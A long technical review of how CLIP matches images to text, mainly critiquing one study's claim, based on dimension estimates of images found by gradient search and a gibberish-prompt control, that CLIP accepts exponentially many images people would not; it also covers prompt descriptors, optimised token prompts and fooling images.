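
The variation has to come from text. Adding random noise directly to the label's vector never helped, and enough noise did harm. This makes sense because noise spread evenly around a vector averages back to the vector's original direction. When the encoder processes random text together with the label, the resulting vectors can centre on a different point, which is evidently slightly better. Averaging may not explain the whole gain, since two random descriptors per label were enough to beat plain CLIP.

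The lower half of the table shows that CLIP responds to what descriptors mean. Descriptors written for the wrong label lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points compared with using none. Random descriptors were harmless when every label got the same ones, but they reduced accuracy when each label got its own small sample. A shared descriptor shifts all the labels in roughly the same way, so much of the shift cancels when CLIP compares them. WaffleCLIP's success doesn't prove that its random strings are meaningless to CLIP, because they don't depend on the label and any meaning they have may mostly cancel.

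Gare and colleagues tested GPT-3's descriptors without the label. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP had an accuracy on ImageNet of 55.3% with the label alone, 59.5% with the label and descriptors, and 15.5% with the descriptors alone. They conclude that the descriptors add little visual evidence. That is a bit strong, because guessing among 1,000 labels would be right 0.1% of the time, and many objects share a description such as "a round shape". Choosing the five best descriptors per label from the same GPT-3 collection, by checking them against training photographs, raised accuracy with descriptors alone to 19.4%.

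Gare and colleagues also argue that sensible descriptors can mislead. GPT-3 describes strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, are colourless. The example is convincing for strawberries, but their results don't show that descriptors generally reduce accuracy on drawings. Adding GPT-3's descriptors to the labels raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 31.6% to 33.8% and lowered it slightly on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and cartoons, from 58.1% to 57.3%.

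### Token strings found by optimisation

Wen and colleagues searched for text that matches a given image, which is the reverse of searching for an image that matches a given prompt. Gradient steps are awkward here because a token is either one fragment or another, with nothing in between. Their method, called PEZ, works around this by keeping two versions of the prompt:

1. Start with the vectors of eight tokens picked at random from the vocabulary.
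2. Make a copy in which the nearest real token's vector replaces each of the eight.
3. Run the copy through the text encoder and compute the gradient of its cosine with the target image.
4. Use that gradient to adjust the original vectors, not the copy, and return to step 2.

The search adjusts the original vectors, so small steps add up until a vector is closer to a different token. If it adjusted the rounded copy, rounding to the nearest token would undo most small steps. After 3,000 rounds, the real tokens nearest to the vectors are the final prompt.

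The resulting prompts mix real words, emojis and gibberish. For a picture of a campfire under a starry sky, the prompt included "campfire" and "milkyway". Wen and colleagues observe that the real words carry a lot of the information about the image. They tested the prompts by generating new pictures from them with Stable Diffusion and measuring how similar these were to the target, using a separate CLIP model that had played no part in the search. For 100 images from LAION, a large web collection, the average cosine similarity was 0.70. This score is between two images, so it isn't comparable with the 0.3 typical of a photograph and its caption. A tool that assembles readable keywords and captions reached 0.71 with about 77 tokens but only 0.54 with eight.

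These strings therefore describe their targets quite efficiently, though a person would struggle to read them. Some of the match is still specific to the model used for the search. Longer prompts kept raising the cosine similarity with the target, but beyond about 16 tokens the pictures from Stable Diffusion didn't improve. When Wen and colleagues stopped requiring the vectors to correspond to real tokens, the similarity of the generated pictures fell to 0.41. The limit to real tokens seems to keep the search close to text that the encoder has learned to interpret.

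### Which prompts are meaningless to the model

Optimised token strings and words like "uccoisegeljaros" look like nonsense to people but have meaning for CLIP, because it associates their fragments with recognisable things. Ordinary pseudowords are close to meaningless for CLIP too, apart from a slight association with sharp or round shapes. WaffleCLIP doesn't establish whether random strings have meaning for CLIP, because its prompts also contain the real label, and comparing labels hides most of what the strings contribute.

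Some text that is meaningful to people is almost useless to CLIP. Gare and colleagues report 3% zero-shot accuracy on iNaturalist, whose labels are the scientific names of species. Part of that failure must be due to the difficulty of telling so many species apart, but replacing each name with a few general descriptive words raised accuracy to 7.25%. CLIP may associate a scientific name with birds in general, as in Millière's explanation of "Apoploe", but not with a particular species.

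A string of random letters is the best candidate for a prompt that means nothing to the model. Salvatore and colleagues' control prompt is a better choice than a pronounceable string because it contains no obvious parts of words. One could check this directly by ranking a large collection of photographs by their cosine similarity to the string and seeing whether the top ones have anything in common.

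## The experiment with a gibberish prompt

Salvatore and colleagues measured the variety of images that CLIP matches very strongly to a prompt. A large variety for "a photo of a bedroom" might simply reflect that bedrooms differ a lot and people photograph them from many angles. That explanation can't apply to a string of random letters, which describes nothing, so they ran the same search and measurements on "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" as on their real prompts.

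### The perceptual manifold of a prompt

The perceptual manifold of a prompt t is the set of all images whose cosine similarity with t is at least 0.6:

PM(t) = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : cos(x, t) ≥ 0.6 }

Here [0, 1]ᴰ is the cube of all images with D pixel values. The set contains images, not the 512-number vectors that CLIP computes from them, so two different images with the same vector count as two members. The set can therefore extend in far more than 512 directions.

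Images in the set are hard to find, although it is easy to test whether a given image belongs to it. Ordinary photographs and random static both score far below 0.6, so picking images at random from the cube or from a photo collection would almost never produce a member.

### The search

Salvatore and colleagues find members with projected gradient ascent:

1. Start with static, by drawing every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
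2. Compute the gradient of the score.
3. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest.
4. Clip the result, so that any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the score has reached the threshold. If it has, stop and keep the image.

The published pseudocode is for ordinary classifiers, where the search increases the logarithm of a class's softmax probability. For CLIP, it presumably increases the cosine similarity instead. The search also has a step limit, in case a run never reaches the threshold.

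Salvatore and colleagues report that plain gradient ascent sometimes got stuck, particularly with CLIP, so they switched to Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step for each pixel value according to its earlier gradients. The search failed for two network-class pairs among the ordinary classifiers they tested, and they mention no such failure for CLIP.

Each run yields one image, and the estimates below use about a million images. These are a biased sample of the perceptual manifold. Every run starts from static and stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, so the sample includes only images that gradient ascent can reach from static, and nearly all of them must score only slightly above 0.6. The search also doesn't favour images that resemble photographs.

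### The participation ratio

The participation ratio (PR) measures how many directions a collection of images varies in. One treats each image as a point in D-dimensional space and computes the covariance matrix of the points. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ_D, are the variances of the collection along D perpendicular directions. The PR is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

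PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

With only three directions, eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1 give a PR of 9/3 = 3. Eigenvalues of 1, 0 and 0 give a PR of 1, because all the variation is along one line. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give a PR of 36/18 = 2, because the two weaker directions count for less than the strong one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the PR as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. It also cites an earlier finding that if the PR is, say, 20, the 20 strongest directions typically account for 70–80% of the variance.

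In pure static, every pixel value varies independently and by the same amount, so all the eigenvalues are equal and the PR is D, the highest value possible. Photographs have a much lower PR because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness, account for most of the variance.

A PR computed from a limited number of images comes out too low. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for how much too low. Their rule has an extra term for cases in which researchers record only some of the variables, such as a fraction of the neurons in a brain region. That term drops out here because every pixel value of every image is available, which leaves

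1 / PR(measured) ≈ 1 / N + 1 / PR(true)

where N is the number of images. For static at 32×32, a million images would give about 3,063 instead of the true 3,072, a negligible error. For static at 224×224 they would give about 131,000 instead of 150,528.

### The two-nearest-neighbour dimension

The PR describes the whole collection, and it can be high even if the images lie on a thin sheet that bends through many directions. The two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) dimension is a local measure, meant to count the directions in which one could move while staying on the sheet. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*.

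For each image, one finds the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour in the collection and the distance r₂ to its second nearest, and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. In a high-dimensional space this ratio tends to be close to 1. To see why, draw a ball around the image with its second neighbour on the surface. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball. The ratio exceeds μ only if the first neighbour falls inside a smaller ball whose radius is 1/μ of the larger one, and in d dimensions the smaller ball has μ⁻ᵈ of the larger one's volume. So the probability that the ratio is at most μ is

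F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ

Half of all ratios are therefore below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.0002 in 3,450. The density of the points doesn't matter, because it cancels out of the ratio.

To get d from data, one rearranges the formula to −log(1 − F) = d · log μ, sorts the N ratios from smallest to largest, and uses i/N as the value of F for the i-th ratio. Plotting −log(1 − i/N) against log μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. The version that Salvatore and colleagues use fits the slope by least squares:

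d₂NN = − Σ log μᵢ · log(1 − i/N) / Σ (log μᵢ)²

Both sums run from i = 1 to N − 1. Facco and colleagues recommend leaving out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can distort the slope. This formula includes those points.

The method works well in low dimensions. Facco and colleagues tested it on 2,500 points in a 14-dimensional cube, treating opposite faces as joined so that the cube had no edges, and it estimated the dimension as 14.09. But they tested it only up to 20 dimensions, and CLIP's perceptual manifolds seem to have thousands.

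At that scale, even an image's nearest neighbours are far away. In a rough calculation for a million 224×224 images of pure static, the distance between two images averages 158.4 and hardly varies. An image's nearest neighbour is about 157.3 away, and the second nearest is only about 0.03% further. If the images were packed densely enough for the method to work, that gap would be about 0.0007%. From the 0.03% gap, the formula gives a dimension of about 3,500, when the true dimension is 150,528.

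Salvatore and colleagues give the same reason, in general terms, for presenting their 2NN values as lower bounds. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and too few samples make the estimate too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports independent tests on sets of 5,000 points drawn from balls of known dimension, in which 2NN estimates fell further below the true dimension as it rose. Facco and colleagues found that sharp edges can make the estimate too high, but only in their low-dimensional tests.

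One can check for this problem by recomputing the estimate with fewer points. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (2026) explains that adding points brings neighbours closer together, so the method picks up finer detail and the estimate can change even though the underlying distribution does not. Facco and colleagues advise looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate is constant. Salvatore and colleagues found that both the PR and the 2NN dimension had levelled off for real photographs. Neither measure had converged for CLIP's perceptual manifolds at a million images, so they treat the PR as a lower bound as well.

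### The measurements

Salvatore and colleagues ran the experiment at two image sizes. At 32×32 pixels, the search could change only 3,072 values, and they enlarged the image before passing it to CLIP. This made the results comparable with those for ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The prompts were "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck". At 224×224 pixels, the search could change all 150,528 values. The model was ViT-B/32, and the prompts described scenes from LSUN, a large photo collection, with the gibberish string as a control.

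| Image size and prompt | Real images, PR | Real images, 2NN | Perceptual manifold, PR | Perceptual manifold, 2NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32, cat | 10 | 21 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| 32×32, truck | 11 | 23 | 2,652 | at least 420 |
| 224×224, LSUN scenes | about 20 | about 45 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
| 224×224, gibberish string | none exist | none exist | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

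Measured by PR, the perceptual manifolds of the scene prompts vary in nearly 7,000 times as many directions as real photographs of those scenes. Salvatore and colleagues describe this gap as four orders of magnitude. The 2NN gap is much smaller, about 77-fold, but the 2NN estimate for the scene prompts is only a lower bound. The 2NN estimate of 45 for real photographs may also be somewhat low, because *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* found underestimates even at a true dimension of 50. That error is very unlikely to account for the whole gap.

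Each pixel in the small images covers roughly a 7×7 block once enlarged, so the search had about a fiftieth as many values to adjust. It still reached a cosine of 0.6, so very fine pixel detail is evidently not necessary for a score that high. The PR at this size was about 86% of the maximum. A standard classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with no robustness to attacks, gave slightly higher estimates, at about 3,000 by the PR and at least 500 by the 2NN dimension.

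According to the paper, the gibberish string's values were "statistically indistinguishable" from those of the scene prompts, but the paper doesn't describe a statistical test. All the samples it shows look like noise to a person, whether the search was for a bedroom or for the random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues call this result "exponential misalignment". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they take the difference in dimension to mean that CLIP confidently assigns to any concept exponentially many images that people would not. They also conclude that the problem isn't limited to networks trained on a fixed list of labels, since CLIP learned from captions and has it too. They think adversarial examples arise because a perceptual manifold this large comes close to every image.

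Their evidence for the last step comes from 18 other networks. They did not attack CLIP themselves, but cite a demonstration of its vulnerability that Fort, one of the three researchers, published in 2021.

They also write that CLIP's perceptual manifolds fill the space of images "almost entirely". This can only refer to the number of directions in which the manifolds extend, not to their volume, because a typical image in that space is static, which scores far below 0.6.

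### What the control shows

The gibberish string's perceptual manifold had the same estimated dimension as the one for bedrooms, so the variety of bedrooms can't explain why their manifold is high-dimensional. If variety were the reason, the gibberish string should have had a much lower-dimensional manifold, or perhaps none at all.

In hindsight this is not very surprising. The threshold constrains only one number, the cosine, which CLIP computes from 150,528 pixel values. An image that meets the threshold can therefore vary in an enormous number of ways and still meet it. This is true whether the text vector comes from a gibberish prompt or a real one, and even if no prompt produces it.

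The close match between the gibberish string and the real prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measurements had little room to differ. The PR can't exceed 150,528, so if every prompt has a PR above 135,000, no two can differ by more than about 11%. The measured values had even less room. By Chun and colleagues' rule, a million images of pure static would give a PR of about 131,000, slightly less than the reported figure. Salvatore and colleagues presumably used somewhat more than a million images (about 1.3 million would be just enough to reach that figure), in which case their samples varied about as evenly in all directions as static does.

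The 2NN values have the same problem. The reported bound of 3,450 is almost exactly what the rough calculation above gives for a million images of untouched static. If the estimate is about 3,500 even for images that CLIP doesn't match to anything in particular, it can't be expected to differ between a bedroom prompt and a prompt of random letters. The experiment shows that all the prompts have a very high PR under this search, but it can't show that their perceptual manifolds are equally large.

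A difference between prompts would have been easier to detect at 32×32, because the measured PR was well below its maximum and the error from the limited sample was tiny. The PRs for the cat and truck prompts were still within 0.1% of each other, which suggests that the prompt matters little at this size too. But these prompts differ only in one ordinary noun, and Salvatore and colleagues report no gibberish control at 32×32.

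The comparison also uses only one gibberish string, which might be unusual. The string lacks the words "a photo of a", so it differs from the scene prompts in form as well as meaning. A fuller test would use many random strings, some of them preceded by those words, along with strings made of common fragments, which tend to pick up some meaning from those fragments.

The perceptual manifolds may overlap. CLIP places all captions in one fairly narrow region, and Freiberger and colleagues found single images that score highly with ten unrelated painting titles at once. In *FoCLIP*, Chen and colleagues later reached an average score of nearly 0.66 with the same titles. Some of the images found for "a photo of a bedroom" might therefore also score above 0.6 with the gibberish string. If most of them did, the similar dimensions would reflect a region of images that CLIP matches to text in general,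 and would be weak evidence of how it represents bedrooms. Scoring each prompt's images against all the other prompts would show whether this is the case, and would take little computation.

A different threshold could also change the comparison. At 0.3, the search would stop much sooner, with images even closer to the static it started from, so the prompts would probably give similar results again. Well above 0.6, some prompts might have no matching images while others still had many, which would make a difference between meaningful and meaningless text easier to detect.

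All the full-size results come from ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of the original CLIP. The paper is a preprint dated 5 March 2026. As of early October 2026 there appears to be no peer-reviewed version, and no one seems to have published a replication of the CLIP experiments with another string, model or threshold.

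## Dimension, volume and the starting point of the search

The full-size images that Salvatore and colleagues found for CLIP vary in over 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, as measured by the participation ratio (PR). They infer that CLIP accepts exponentially many images that people would not. Whether this follows depends on what kind of dimension the PR measures and on how much of the variety comes from CLIP rather than from the random static that each search starts with.

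### Topological dimension

The topological dimension of a set is, roughly, the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving it. A line has dimension 1 and a solid ball has dimension 3, however small the ball is.

By this definition, CLIP's perceptual manifold for a prompt has the highest possible dimension if it contains even one image that scores above 0.6. The cosine changes continuously with the pixel values, so one can change all 150,528 of them slightly, in almost any combination, and stay above the threshold. The set of images that a person would call a cat also has the highest possible dimension, because someone who sees a cat in a photograph still sees it after every pixel value has moved by one step out of 255.

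An image has 150,528 pixel values. Fixing its cosine with one prompt puts one equation on those values, which in general removes one direction in which the image can change and leaves 150,527. Fixing all 512 entries of CLIP's image vector puts 512 equations on them, which in general still leaves 150,528 − 512 = 150,016 directions in which the image can change without changing its vector.

This count assumes that some image produces the vector in question and that the 512 equations are independent near that image. It doesn't depend on the prompt or the quality of the encoder. Even an encoder that described every picture as well as 512 numbers allow would leave the same 150,016 directions free, so a high topological dimension isn't evidence that CLIP processes images differently from people.

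The PR describes how evenly a sample of images spreads over the available directions. It varies a lot between networks whose accepted sets all have the same topological dimension, so it must measure something other than that dimension. Salvatore and colleagues report an average PR of about 250 for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and about 3,000 for a classifier with no robustness. The PR can be informative, but it is a property of the sample and so depends on how one collects the images.

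### High dimension with almost no volume

Salvatore and colleagues infer numbers of images from dimension, noting that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But a set can have a very high dimension and almost no volume.

Images picked at random from a cube with sides of 0.99 inside the unit cube of all images vary equally in all 150,528 directions, so their PR is the maximum. The smaller cube's volume is 0.99 to the power of 150,528, or about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ of the whole. With sides of 0.5, the PR would still be the maximum and the volume would be about 10⁻⁴⁵³¹³. The PR doesn't depend on the cube's size because it is a ratio in which the overall size of the variation cancels out.

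If each pixel value has 256 levels, there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images of this size. The cube with sides of 0.99 still contains about 10³⁶¹⁸⁵⁰ of them, though this is a negligible share of the total.

Exponentially many images can easily match one prompt, for people as well as for CLIP. If every pixel value of one cat photograph can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ versions of that photograph, and a person would call all of them cats. The interesting difference is that CLIP also matches the prompt to images that look like static, which can be seen without a dimension estimate.

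The volume of CLIP's perceptual manifold is the probability that a random static image scores at least 0.6 with the prompt. Static typically scores far below 0.6, so this probability is presumably tiny.

The search could provide a rough check on the volume without extra computation. Every run starts from a new static image and would stop immediately if that image scored 0.6. If none of a million runs did so, the volume would very likely be below three millionths of the cube. This is only an upper limit, and the true value could be thousands of orders of magnitude smaller.

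Salvatore and colleagues use a volume estimate in a toy model of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They represent the accepted set as an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions, with half-axes between 6 and 30, and say that its volume roughly matches their estimate for the classifier with no robustness. Such an ellipsoid has a volume of about 10²⁷⁵, but the cube that contains every possible image has a volume of 1, so the classifier's real accepted set can't be anywhere near that large.

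The error arises because, in thousands of dimensions, an ellipsoid with the same spread as a set of points in the cube extends far outside the cube. Even an ellipsoid with the same covariance as the whole cube has a volume of about 10²³⁴. The toy model may still be useful for thinking about distances, but it doesn't support the idea that the accepted set has a large volume.

### What plain static would score

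The PR of untouched static is the natural baseline for the reported values, and a limited sample lowers it. To see why, suppose there are N static images with D pixel values each, and each value has variance σ². The covariance matrix has D diagonal entries, all close to σ². The other entries, nearly D² of them, would be zero with unlimited data, but with N images each is slightly off, with an average squared error of σ⁴/N.

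The PR equals the squared sum of the diagonal entries divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries. For static this gives

PR ≈ (Dσ²)² / (Dσ⁴ + D²σ⁴/N) = D / (1 + D/N)

which agrees with the rule that Chun and colleagues derived for the error from a limited sample. The table compares this baseline, for a million images, with the values that Salvatore and colleagues report. The 2NN baselines come from a rough calculation of the distances between static images.

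| Model and image size | PR of static | Reported PR | 2NN dimension of static | Reported 2NN dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 32×32 | 3,063 | about 3,000 | about 450 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, 32×32 | 3,063 | 2,650 | about 450 | at least 412 |
| ResNet-50, 224×224 | about 130,800 | over 130,000 | about 3,500 | not measured |
| CLIP, 224×224 | about 130,800 | over 135,000 | about 3,500 | at least 3,450 |

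Most of the reported values are close to those of plain static. The clearest exception is the PR for CLIP at 32×32, which is 2,650, about 13% below the baseline. At that PR, the variances along different directions typically differ from their average by about 40%, so the search or the model has made these images somewhat different from static.

The value for CLIP at full size is slightly above its baseline, presumably because the sample was somewhat larger than a million.

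The formula also accounts for the lack of convergence. For full-size static, the PR would be about 60,000 with 100,000 images, 131,000 with a million and 148,000 with ten million. Salvatore and colleagues found that the estimates for robust ImageNet classifiers levelled off as the sample approached a million, while the estimate for the standard ResNet-50 kept rising, as expected if its images were still mostly static.

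*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a similar bias in measurements of transformers' internal representations. Noise of about equal strength in every direction raises the PR towards the total number of dimensions, while a limited sample lowers it. The static left over from the start of the search raises the PR of the noise-like images in the same way.

### Starting the search somewhere else

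Each image the search finds is its starting image plus the change the search made. If that change is small, most of the variety in the collection comes from the starting images.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a search on 32×32 images only ever pushes them along the same ten directions, by random amounts. The starting images are either static or plain rectangles of a random uniform colour. Both kinds of starting image have the same total variance, 256. Static spreads it over 3,072 directions, while the uniform colours have only three (more or less red, green and blue). Ignoring the edges of the cube, the PR of the final images would be:

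| Average squared length of the push | PR, starting from static | PR, starting from uniform colours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2,951 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 335 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 40 | 9.2 |

With a short push, the PR is close to 3,000 for one set of starting images and close to 3 for the other, although the search changes both sets in the same way. When the search starts from static, the PR also falls steeply as the push gets longer, even though the push always uses the same ten directions. Salvatore and colleagues found that networks with a lower PR tend to have accepted sets further from static. The method may produce part of that relationship, because a search that travels further leaves less of the original static in the result.

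An unreviewed blog critique of the paper reports a PR of about 3 and a 2NN dimension of about 13 when the search starts from uniform colours instead of static. Its author describes the post as an early attempt and doesn't claim that 3 is the right answer. The author argues that the method can give almost any value, and that Salvatore and colleagues didn't justify choosing a starting point that produces very high ones.

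The PR of 3 is about what the table predicts for short pushes. But uniform colours are hardly a neutral starting point, because they are a tiny and unusual part of the cube. Static samples the cube evenly, and the critique accepts that it is a reasonable choice in most cases. A better measurement might subtract each starting image from its final image and compute the PR of the changes. In the made-up example, this would give 10 in every row with a push. In a real search, the changes would still depend somewhat on the starting images, because the gradient is different at each of them.

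The critique also objects that Salvatore and colleagues use the dimension of ordinary photographs as the dimension of the human concept, although people recognise cats in many other images too. In the critique's experiment, adding noise to real images raised both estimates for the human set to about 250.

This is easy to believe. If photographs of cats were shrunk to fill the middle quarter of a 224×224 image and surrounded by static, anyone could still see the cats. Assuming the pixel values in the photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, these images would have a PR of roughly 500, compared with about 20 for the photographs alone. More static would give a higher PR, and there is no obvious place to stop, so I would not treat 250 as an estimate of anything about human vision either. The example does show that the original comparison measures different things, since the machine's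 side includes whatever the search can reach and the human side includes only pictures that someone chose to photograph.

### The case for distance

Even if the PR is near the baseline because the search barely had to change the static, that short distance is itself striking, because it means that accepted images lie very close to random points in the cube. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers with the highest PRs, Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance from static to the accepted set falls towards zero, compared with an average of 512 between two random images. The distances were slightly shorter when they started the search from real photographs.

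This is a fair defence of the research, but it makes the length of the pushes the important result, and the PR is a poor measure of length. Long pushes in very varied directions would also keep the PR high, so a high PR doesn't prove that the pushes were short, and their length has to be measured directly. The published distances are for ordinary classifiers, and a search that raises CLIP's cosine from 0.25 to 0.6 may need longer pushes.

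Short distances don't imply a large volume either. The 32×32 images whose average pixel value is exactly 0.5 form a flat slice through the cube with no volume, yet the average squared distance from static to this slice is only 1/12. A set with a large volume can also be far from a particular image. The images with an average above 0.5 take up half of the cube, but a dark photograph with an average of 0.2 is at a squared distance of at least 276 from all of them.

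### Cutting the image space with random subspaces

Another way to measure dimension doesn't rely on the spread of a sample. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) restricts the search to random flat slices of the image space and measures how many dimensions a slice needs before it contains an accepted image.

The method relies on a fact about flat spaces. In three dimensions, a randomly placed line and plane almost always meet, because their dimensions add up to 3, while two random lines almost always miss. In D dimensions, two flat spaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. If slices of dimension d reliably hit a class's set and smaller ones don't, the set behaves like a flat space of dimension D − d. The procedure is:

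1. Pick a training image that doesn't belong to the target class.
2. Pick d random perpendicular directions. The slice consists of all the images that one can make by adding combinations of these directions to the training image.
3. Search within the slice for the image with the highest probability of the target class.
4. Repeat with new images and directions, and with other values of d, to find the d at which the search typically reaches a probability of 50%.

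For a ResNet with over 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 directions were enough for each of the ten classes. This puts the dimension of every class's set above 3,000 out of 3,072. Fort and colleagues also drew the starting images from other distributions and found no effect.

That result partly answers the critique. The search here starts from photographs, so the high dimension of these sets isn't just an artefact of starting from static. But Fort and colleagues define an "effective dimension" based on how large a set appears from the starting image, so its size and distance both matter. This differs from topological dimension, which would be 3,072 for every class.

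In the simplest case, the accepted set is a ball. If its radius is r and its centre is at a distance L from the starting image, its effective dimension is about D × r²/L². To get 3,000 out of 3,072, the radius must be about 98.8% of the distance to the centre, so the starting image must be almost touching the ball. A small ball close by gives the same result as a large ball further away if r/L is the same. The high values are therefore evidence that the accepted sets are close to the starting image relative to their size, but they provide little information about volume.

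Fort and colleagues found that this dimension was higher for wider networks and for networks trained on more images, and lower for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. It was also higher for networks that were more robust to corrupted images, which is the most surprising of these results in light of the later work. To test robustness, they compared networks of 11 widths, each trained from 15 random initialisations, on images with added random noise and on a benchmark with 15 types of corruption. They took measurements for only two of the ten classes because of the computation required.

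Salvatore and colleagues report the opposite relationship, with a lower PR in more robust networks. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues tested random noise and other corruptions not optimised against the network, and their networks had no special training against attacks. Their wider networks were also more accurate, which could explain both the higher dimension and the better handling of corruption. Still, lower dimension can't mean greater robustness as a general rule if the relationship depends this much on the definition of dimension and the type of robustness.

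Fort and Ganguli, two of the three people who wrote the 2026 paper, also worked on the 2022 one. The 2026 paper describes earlier research on decision boundaries and adversarial robustness as purely local, and it doesn't cite the 2022 paper. Comparing the two methods on the same networks would have been useful.

Averaging the probabilities of independently trained networks was the exception to the 2022 pattern, because it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. For small groups, the number of directions a slice needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. This makes sense if each network adds its own constraints and an image has to meet all of them.

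The 2022 paper also gives several dimensions for real CIFAR-10 images of a single class. The effective dimension was about 4.5, and about 98 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. The paper reports a PR of about 260, whereas Salvatore and colleagues give about 10. The 260 can't come from applying the usual PR formula to the same data, because if 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, the PR can't exceed about 121. Perhaps the calculation used a different version of the formula. All these values are far below 3,000, so there is a gap between photographs and accepted images whichever value is used, but its size varies a lot.

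The 2022 study doesn't cover CLIP. But its method would suit the gibberish control well, because one could compare how many random directions it takes for CLIP to reach 0.6 with the random letters and with "a photo of a bedroom". The ceiling that static imposes on the PR wouldn't limit this comparison.

### Counting images by their output

To support a claim about volume, one has to estimate what share of all possible images a network accepts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for small networks. Picking images at random doesn't work, since nearly all of them are static with similar outputs. Their method adapts an algorithm from statistical physics that estimates how many states of a system have each energy, with images in place of states and the network's output in place of energy:

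1. Divide the possible outputs into bins and give every bin the same estimated count.
2. Propose a small change to the current image. Favour changes that lead to a bin with a lower estimated count, and usually reject those that lead to a bin with a higher one.
3. Raise the estimated count of the bin where the image ends up.
4. Once the search has visited all the bins about equally often, make the increases smaller and start another round.

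The search keeps moving away from common outputs because their estimated counts rise quickly. Once it spends equal time in every bin, the estimated counts should be proportional to the true numbers of images. Liu and colleagues added gradients to the method to choose which pixels to change. Without gradients, the search was still stuck near the most common output after 60 million steps, which took about ten days.

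They first tested the method on black-and-white images of 5×5 pixels. There are only about 34 million of these, so they could run the network on every one, and the estimates matched the true counts almost exactly. They then applied it to a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 28×28 greyscale images with 97.8% accuracy.

Real digits gave outputs between about −20 and 12. Most possible images gave an output of around −55, so the network presumably labels them as zeros with confidence. Images with an output of −20 were rarer by a factor of about e²⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁶⁹. Even among images with the same outputs as real digits, those a person could recognise were too rare to appear in the samples Liu and colleagues inspected.

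If that reading of the sign is right, this network labels nearly the whole space of images "0" and only a vanishingly small fraction of it "1". Both sets have full topological dimension, so comparing their dimensions would not have revealed this difference in volume.

The exact counts are not fully reliable. Liu and colleagues estimate that images with an output of 18 are rarer than the most common kind by a factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰. But there are only 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, so fewer than one image would have that output. The estimate must be wrong at that end of the range. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof the combined method converges, and they draw no conclusions about the distribution for ResNet-18, a larger network, because its search was still converging.

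For CLIP, the output would be the cosine similarity between an image and a given prompt, and the share of images scoring above 0.6 would be the volume of the perceptual manifold. Running the method for a bedroom prompt and for the random letters would show whether the two sets are similar in size. This isn't practical yet, because a full-size CLIP image has 192 times as many pixel values as one of these digits, and Liu and colleagues say that images like those in ImageNet will need more efficient samplers.

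## Why the images found look like noise

All the images that Salvatore and colleagues show for CLIP look like static, whether the search was for a bedroom or for random letters. The cause could be the model, if its scores depend on patterns that people can't see. It could also be the random static that each search starts from, or the search method, which may reach such patterns first even if recognisable images would score just as well. To separate these causes, researchers can change one and keep the others fixed, and several studies come close to this.

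### Fooling images before CLIP

The problem is older than CLIP. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that a classifier labels with near certainty although a person sees nothing of that label in them. They called these "fooling images". Their main network was AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and they searched in three ways:

- **Evolving single pixels.** Each image starts as static. The search changes pixel values at random and keeps the changes that raise the network's confidence. The results still look like static.
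- **Evolving patterns.** A small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The results look like abstract designs.
- **Gradient ascent.** The search starts from the average ImageNet image plus a trace of noise. The results are blurry and mostly unrecognisable.

Each method reached a confidence of at least 99% for some labels, so the look of the images depended heavily on the search. The evolved patterns often shared features with the real object, such as orange on blue for "starfish" and red stitching on white for "baseball". Static was also much harder to evolve than patterns. The single-pixel search had a median confidence of 22% across the 1,000 labels after 20,000 generations, while the pattern search had 88% after 5,000.

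Nguyen and colleagues made the gradient images more recognisable by blurring them slightly after every step and shrinking the pixel values towards the average. This lowered the network's confidence a little, and with stronger blurring its confidence never reached 99% for many labels.

They suggested that a classifier only learns boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part real images occupy. Salvatore and colleagues made a similar argument more than a decade later.

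### What is left of the starting image

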